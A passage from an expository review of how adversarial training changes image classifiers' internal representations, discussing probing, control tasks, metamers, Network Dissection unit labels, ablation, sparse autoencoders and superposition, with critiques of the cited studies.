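|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% |
| Car models | 51.35% | 44.54% |
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 38.52% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% |
| Textures | 70.38% | 70.32% |
| Pet breeds | 92.08% | 91.92% |

The texture row is not good evidence that adversarial training leaves texture information intact, because the team chose the training budget that gave the best transfer for each task. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks, so the network in the texture row may be only slightly robust. Comparing texture accuracy across fixed budgets would be a better test.

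Image size helps explain the large gains on the two CIFAR datasets. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels repeats each pixel about 49 times, which multiplies the ℓ2 distance between two images by seven. Class differences that an attacker could have erased in the small images may then be too large to erase within the same budget. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the training budget had almost the same effect on all the datasets. They regard this as support for their explanation but not final proof.

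Greater reliance on shape doesn't seem to be the main reason for the better transfer. Robust networks also outperformed networks trained on repainted images on every dataset in this comparison.

### Presence without use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its predictions. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the last hidden layer has 2,048 activations, but the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the 1,000 class scores, which are determined by at most 999 independent linear combinations of those activations. This leaves at least 1,049 dimensions along which the activations can change without altering any probability. A probe can still read a property from those dimensions, but its accuracy then doesn't show whether the network uses that property to choose a class.

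A linear probe can fail even when a layer contains the information, because it misses anything that takes a further non-linear step to extract. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that success reflects the layer and not the probe. Others prefer the most powerful probes, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer.

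Islam and colleagues found that replacing a one-layer read-out with a three-layer one raised the mask score from 70.6 to 79.8 for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and from 48.0 to 58.0 for an untrained one. Because the gains were about equal, they probably came from the more powerful read-out and not from shape information that training had added.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with language models, where a typical probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

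$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer ones on the real task but less accurate on random labels, which makes them more selective. A similar control for cue-conflict images could give each object photograph a random label and keep that label whatever texture is applied. The test images would show the same photographs with new textures. If a probe scored 70% on the true shapes and 45% on the random labels, much of its success could be due to memorising photographs.

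Selectivity may also be low because the activations identify each word and so contain what is needed to look up its random label. Control tasks assume that the activations contain no information about these labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that a task which rewards pure memorisation is too unlike the real one to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points less than on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

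A control task tests only the probe, so it can't show whether the classifier uses the information the probe finds. Even a probe with perfect selectivity could be reading one of the 1,049 dimensions that have no effect on the output.

### Removing the information

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's activations and measuring the effect on the network's ordinary task. One question was whether BERT, a language model, needs part-of-speech information to predict words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

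In the simplest form of removal, a probe finds a direction u, of length 1, that separates two textures. The experimenter then subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it and passes the result to the remaining layers:

$$h'=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u$$

If a new probe can still read the texture from h′, the experimenter removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe can read it. In the worked example, one could remove texture from both networks and then measure their accuracy on ordinary photographs. If accuracy fell more in the standard network, that would suggest it relies more on texture, which the probe accuracies alone could not establish.

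Removal can also destroy information about other properties. Suppose one activation is +1 for fur and −1 for bare skin, and another is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. The two agree in 90% of the photographs, and the network's answer depends only on the outline. The first probe for texture uses the first activation, and removing that activation doesn't change the output. But a second probe can still predict texture from the outline activation with 90% accuracy. Removing that activation as well reduces the network's accuracy to chance, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that the network relied on texture.

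Using cue-conflict images to find the directions avoids this error, because the outlines in those images don't predict the textures. More generally, an experimenter can check whether probes for other properties still work after the removal, and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. The comparison with random directions matters because the removal gives later layers activations unlike any from training, much as blanking out pixels gives a network unfamiliar images. An experimenter can also work at a smaller scale by removing single units.

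### Rebuilding an image from its activations

Ilyas and colleagues built their edited training sets by reconstruction, changing the pixels of a starting image until its activations R matched those of a target image:

$$x'=\arg\min_x\;\|R(x)-R(x_{\text{target}})\|_2$$

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the same method to compare standard and robust (ℓ2-trained) ResNet-50 networks, matching a target image's last activations before the class scores. The standard network often produced an image that still looked like the starting photograph, although its activations nearly matched the target's, while the robust network produced one that resembled the target, whatever the starting image. This also worked when the target was a photograph from a class absent from the training data or a structured random pattern.

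Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the pixels could change. A small change was enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target's, but the robust network's match remained poor until the limit was much larger than the one used in adversarial training. They take this as a sign that two images may need to look alike to have similar activations in a robust network.

The distances alone don't establish resemblance. Suppose a layer has a single activation, the average of all pixel values. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 in a 224×224 color image requires an ℓ2 change of at least 116, nearly 40 times a budget of 3, but the result is only a brighter version of the starting photograph. The evidence for resemblance therefore comes from the example images, which the team judged without a formal test on people.

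Gradient descent also changes the image only in ways the activations are sensitive to, so it can produce a poor image even when the activations contain enough information for a good one. Another approach is to train a decoder network to turn activations back into images, but the decoder also learns what typical images look like, which can make a layer seem to contain more information than it does. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* therefore compares decoders for a trained network with decoders for a random network and with decoders trained together with the network they read.

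### Whether people recognise the reconstructions

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer is an image that differs from another but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. The team generated each metamer from noise and accepted it only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the original. About 20 people in each experiment then assigned the metamers to one of 16 categories, where guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

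For ten standard networks, participants' recognition of metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing at the last ones. Metamers from networks trained without labels were little easier to recognise. Those from adversarially trained networks were clearly easier, for both ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The effect size, partial eta squared, was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure compares the effect of training with the unexplained variation among participants, so the difference is large and consistent, but the value doesn't give its size in percentage points. Metamers from late layers of the robust networks were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs, even though participants chose from only 16 answers, which makes guessing easier.

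Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- **Random perturbations:** Training on random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. The difference between adversarial and random training had an effect size above 0.86.
- **Smoothing:** Adding a preference for smooth images while generating the metamers of a standard AlexNet made them easier to recognise, but they remained well behind those of the robust network (effect size above 0.81).
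- **Shape bias:** Networks trained on repainted images had metamers as unrecognisable as those of standard networks, so a strong preference for shape is not enough.
- **Degree of robustness:** Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

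The last comparison suggests that adversarial training does something beyond making a network robust. A comparison of two modified AlexNets suggests the same. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers.

### What the network discards

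A metamer, unlike a probe, can provide evidence of what a network does not use. If two images produce exactly the same activations at one layer, every later layer receives the same input, so no difference between the images can affect the network's output. In practice the activations match only approximately, but closely enough that the network assigns both images the same class.

This conclusion applies to the whole difference between two images, not to each part of it. A network that adds two pixel values gives the same result for 1 and 0 as for 0 and 1, although it uses both pixels. An unrecognisable metamer of a cat therefore shows that the network can produce the same activations without a recognisable outline, because other patterns in the image make up for its absence. The network may still use the outline when it is present.

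Adversarial training changes which differences between images a network discards. The activations respond less to small changes in an image, but more to large changes that leave an object unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also recognised the robust networks' metamers more often, but generally failed to recognise metamers from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. They conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to a single network.

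The failure on standard metamers is compatible with the retraining experiments, in which a new network learned something about ordinary photographs from images that a standard network had helped rebuild from noise. A pattern too weak to decide a trained network's answer for one noisy image can still be learned from thousands of such images.

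## Labelling and removing single units

A probe uses a whole layer at once, so it doesn't show what any single unit does. To study individual units, researchers compare the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people have labelled, or switch the unit off and count how many predictions change. Chen and colleagues did both with the networks whose cue-conflict scores appeared earlier.

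### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The labelling method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A convolutional unit produces an activation map, with one value for each position in the image. The method labels a unit in five steps:

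1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, such as "dog" or "striped", add up the area where the marked region and the concept overlap, and divide it by the total area that either one covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
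5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts after merging synonyms, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives the same number. Chen and colleagues give a figure of about 1,400, probably because the numbers listed for the six categories add up to 1,376.

Very different units can have an IoU of 0.04. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept also covers 0.5% of them, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the marked region lies on the concept. If the concept covers 12.5%, 0.04 is the highest possible score, reached only when the whole marked region lies on the concept.

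*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 4% IoU threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best examples shown have an IoU of only 30%, it notes, and only a small fraction of a ResNet's units pass 4% for any concept. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by reporting that changing the threshold changes how many units get a label but not how the networks rank. They also asked people to check the labels of units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

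Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, and the network makes the same predictions if a later layer undoes it. The number of "dog" units therefore depends partly on whether the network represents dogs along single units. If adversarial training changes this alignment, the count can change even if the layer contains as much information about dogs as before.

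### Unit labels in standard and robust networks

Chen and colleagues labelled 1,152 channels in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50, and compared the standard and robust versions of each network. Robust GoogLeNet has 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard version, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. Robust AlexNet has 117% more colour units than its standard version but only 7% more texture units, and 28% fewer object units. The increases in colour and texture units are often larger in later layers.

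The team trained the robust networks separately from the standard ones, so the numbers show a difference in totals and not changes in particular units, although the paper describes neurons shifting their roles. The difference also appears without adversarial training. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images has more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units. Further training on ordinary photographs gave it fewer texture units and more object and part units again.

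The object labels also differ. Robust AlexNet has 30 fewer "dog" units, 13 fewer "cat" units and 11 fewer "person" units than standard AlexNet, but 40 more "sky" units and 12 more "ceiling" units. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simpler objects. Skies and ceilings are also large, uniform areas that are usually in the background, so the result fits the evidence that ℓ2-trained networks depend more on an object's surroundings. This support is weak because a unit labelled "sky" may respond to any smooth, pale area.

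Robust units also respond to fewer concepts. With a looser IoU threshold of 0.01, the average unit matches 22.43 concepts in robust AlexNet and 26.07 in standard AlexNet, and the difference is similar in ResNet-50. These counts don't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker has a strictly smaller set of inputs to exploit. The counts come from ordinary labelled images, and an attacker can create pixel combinations that no such image contains.

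Smoother filters could explain some of these simpler responses, but the filters' average total variation falls only in AlexNet and GoogLeNet and rises slightly in ResNet-50. Total variation also depends on the size of the weights, so doubling every weight in a filter doubles its total variation without making its pattern any rougher. ResNet-50 normalises the output of each convolution, which cancels such changes in size, so the small rise may not affect what the network computes.

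### Texture units in networks that follow shape

When the robust networks' answers match either the shape or the texture in a cue-conflict image, they match the shape about two thirds of the time, yet these networks have more units labelled "texture". To find out what these units do, Chen and colleagues set each channel to zero, one at a time, and reran the network on the cue-conflict images. A channel's shape score is the number of images that the network originally classified by shape but labelled differently without that channel. Its texture score is the same count for images originally classified by texture.

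In both standard and robust AlexNet, removing a texture-labelled unit changed some shape answers as well as texture answers. The average texture score of these units was almost twice their shape score in the standard network, but about equal to it in the robust network. The paper concludes that texture-labelled units in robust AlexNet favour neither shape nor texture.

That conclusion rests on raw counts, but the two networks give very different numbers of shape and texture answers. Standard AlexNet gives 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers, so a unit that mattered equally to both would have a texture score 2.8 times its shape score. The actual ratio is below 2. Robust AlexNet gives 1.9 times as many shape answers as texture answers, so equal scores mean that removing a unit is almost twice as likely to change a given texture answer as a given shape answer.

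The same correction can be applied to the three units the paper shows in detail. In the last column, a value above 1 means that removing the unit changed a larger share of texture answers than of shape answers.

| Unit | Label and IoU | Shape score | Texture score | Texture share ÷ shape share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet, layer 4 | Spiralled, 0.057 | 18 | 22 | 0.4 |
| Standard AlexNet, layer 5 | Cobwebbed, 0.054 | 3 | 17 | 2.0 |
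| Robust AlexNet, layer 5 | Banded, 0.041 | 17 | 19 | 2.1 |

After the correction, texture-labelled units in robust AlexNet seem to favour texture, but this could be unrelated to their labels. A network that rarely classifies by texture may be less confident when it does, so almost any disturbance would change those answers. Chen and colleagues found a similar balance of raw scores for robust AlexNet's object and colour units, which suggests that the ratio reflects the network's mix of answers more than what particular units do.

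Their more basic finding, that units labelled "texture" also contribute to answers that match the shape, doesn't depend on this ratio. The "spiralled" unit responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks, and removing it changed some answers in which AlexNet had recognised a clock or car by its shape. The "banded" unit helps robust AlexNet recognise both the shapes and textures of knives and bottles.

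The puzzle therefore comes largely from the labels. Broden has 47 textures, including "striped" and "banded", and Bau and colleagues note that a unit cannot get a good score for a concept missing from the collection. A unit that detects straight edges may get the label "banded" because banded pictures contain many edges, even if later layers use it to find the side of a bottle. Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes to the list of concepts. Object labels can mislead in the opposite way, since a "dog" unit could respond mainly to fur, and losing it might make a network less dependent on texture.

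### Units that back each other up

Removing one unit at a time can miss units that do the same job. Suppose two units both detect the rim of a clock, and the clock score is

$$s=\min(u_1+u_2,\;1)$$

with u₁ = u₂ = 1. Removing either unit leaves the score at 1, so each appears to have no effect, but removing both lowers it to 0. A small shape or texture score therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use what the unit detects.

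Robust and standard networks could differ in how many backup units they have for each feature. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network cannot depend on any one of them, may be a parallel. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout reduced their estimate of the number of features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that each feature then occupies several units, which leaves room for fewer features. If adversarial training also spread features over more units, removing single units would make robust networks seem to depend on each feature less than they do. Chen and colleagues' scores would not show this. A better test would remove all the texture-labelled units in a layer together and compare the effect with removing the same number of other units.

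Setting a unit to zero can also exaggerate its importance. A unit whose activation is always 5 carries no information about the image, but the next layer was trained with that 5 as input, and replacing it with 0 may change the prediction. Replacing the activation with its average value avoids this error. The shape and texture scores count only changed labels, so they miss a unit whose removal lowers the correct class's score without changing the predicted label.

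### Images synthesised to excite a unit

Instead of looking for labelled images that excite a unit, researchers can synthesise one. They start from noise or a photograph and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;a_k(x)$$

Here a_k is the activation of unit k. The procedure is almost the same as a PGD attack, except that it maximises the activation instead of the loss. In a standard network, faint, noise-like patterns often raise the activation fastest, so the result looks like noise unless researchers add a preference for smooth or natural images. In their work on robust representations, Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable patterns from a robust ResNet-50 without adding this preference.

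Adversarial training can produce this difference because it penalises sensitivity to faint patterns. If a faint pattern could strongly activate a unit that affects the prediction, an attacker could use it to raise the loss. Once training has removed most of these sensitivities, raising the unit's activation requires larger, more visible changes. This applies less to units with little effect on the prediction, because making them robust does little to reduce the training loss.

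A natural-looking synthesised image can still mislead viewers about a unit's role. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which the synthesised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units responded to ordinary photographs. They also found signs that unmodified networks process synthesised images differently from photographs. Adversarial training does not prevent this mismatch, because it constrains the network only within a small distance of the training photographs, and synthesised images are usually much further away.

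### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far examine single units, but a network may represent a feature along a direction that mixes many units. The rotation experiment shows how easily units can then lose their labels. If the features are also in superposition, their directions overlap, and no choice of units can separate them all.

A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations h from a few items in a large dictionary:

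$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Each d is a direction in the layer, each z is its strength for the current image, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising their sum or by allowing only the k largest to be non-zero. Researchers can then study or remove a dictionary item as they would a unit.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses sparse autoencoders to compare standard and robust ImageNet networks. The networks are the public ResNet-18 models of Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders have k = 8, 16 or 32 and are trained on activations rescaled separately for each network. (The paper gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512.) For the same k, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.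 The paper interprets this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder with a fixed dictionary should do better when there are fewer features to separate.

The paper proposes no other explanation for the lower error, but the activations of a robust network might vary mainly along fewer dimensions. That would make them easier to rebuild, even if the features within those dimensions overlapped as much as before. Rescaling each network's activations doesn't rule this out, because it leaves the correlations between units in place.

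The same paper reports that attacks activate more dictionary items. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average number of active items was 126 for clean images, 128 for a one-step attack and 351 for PGD. The increase fits the idea that an attacker combines many small overlaps. It could also mean that the autoencoder needs more items to describe activations unlike those of the ordinary images it was trained on.

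### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Bereska and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial training reduces superposition and found that it can also have the opposite effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and computed each item's share p of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four items with equal shares give F = 4. If one item has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

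In small networks trained on images of handwritten digits or clothing, adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number in early layers by up to half but multiplied it by up to four in the last two stages. Cutting the network's width to a quarter eliminated the increase in the late stages.

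These results may be compatible with the ImageNet ones. A ResNet-18 has to separate 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only ten on CIFAR-10, and the pattern Bereska and colleagues found would predict fewer features on the harder task. But they didn't test this on ImageNet, and the two papers measure different things. An autoencoder's error can fall while F rises because the activation spreads more evenly over its dictionary. Bereska and colleagues also warn that F depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is more useful for comparisons than as a literal count of features.

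Even if robust networks have less superposition, this wouldn't prove that superposition made the standard ones vulnerable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (a revised version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. With ten classes and only two units in that layer, the directions for different classes have to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the other eight. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 with two units, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

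Part of this trend follows from geometry. With two units, an attack can move the activations towards the target class in only a few directions, so the other scores are easier to predict. The experiment still shows that overlap influences attacks on trained image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and leave the effect of adversarial training on the overlaps to future work.

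### Simpler features and smaller circuits

A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that can reproduce a particular behaviour when the rest are disabled. If adversarial training simplifies a network's features, its circuits might also be smaller. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, but used a language model, GPT-2 Small, so the result is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. He continued training two copies of the model on the same text, and trained one of them to withstand attacks on its internal representation of each word. Both copies still chose the right name to complete a sentence more than 99% of the time.

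On this task, the robust copy used 26% fewer autoencoder features (1,196 compared with 1,612). The size of its circuit depended on how closely the circuit had to match the full model. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections were needed.

| Behaviour recovered | Standard copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

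Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the true numbers may be lower. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other attack strengths and another body of text. At 70%, the standard copy needs fewer connections even though it uses more features, so the number of features doesn't reliably predict how much of a network researchers have to examine.

Another of his measures supports the alternative explanation for the ImageNet autoencoder results. As adversarial training became stronger, more of the activations' variance lay in a few dimensions. If the same happens in robust ResNets, autoencoders could rebuild their activations more accurately without any reduction in overlap. Measuring how the variance of the ResNet-18 activations is distributed would test this. Removing autoencoder features from standard and robust classifiers, then running the classifiers on cue-conflict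 images, would show more directly which features each network uses for shape and texture.
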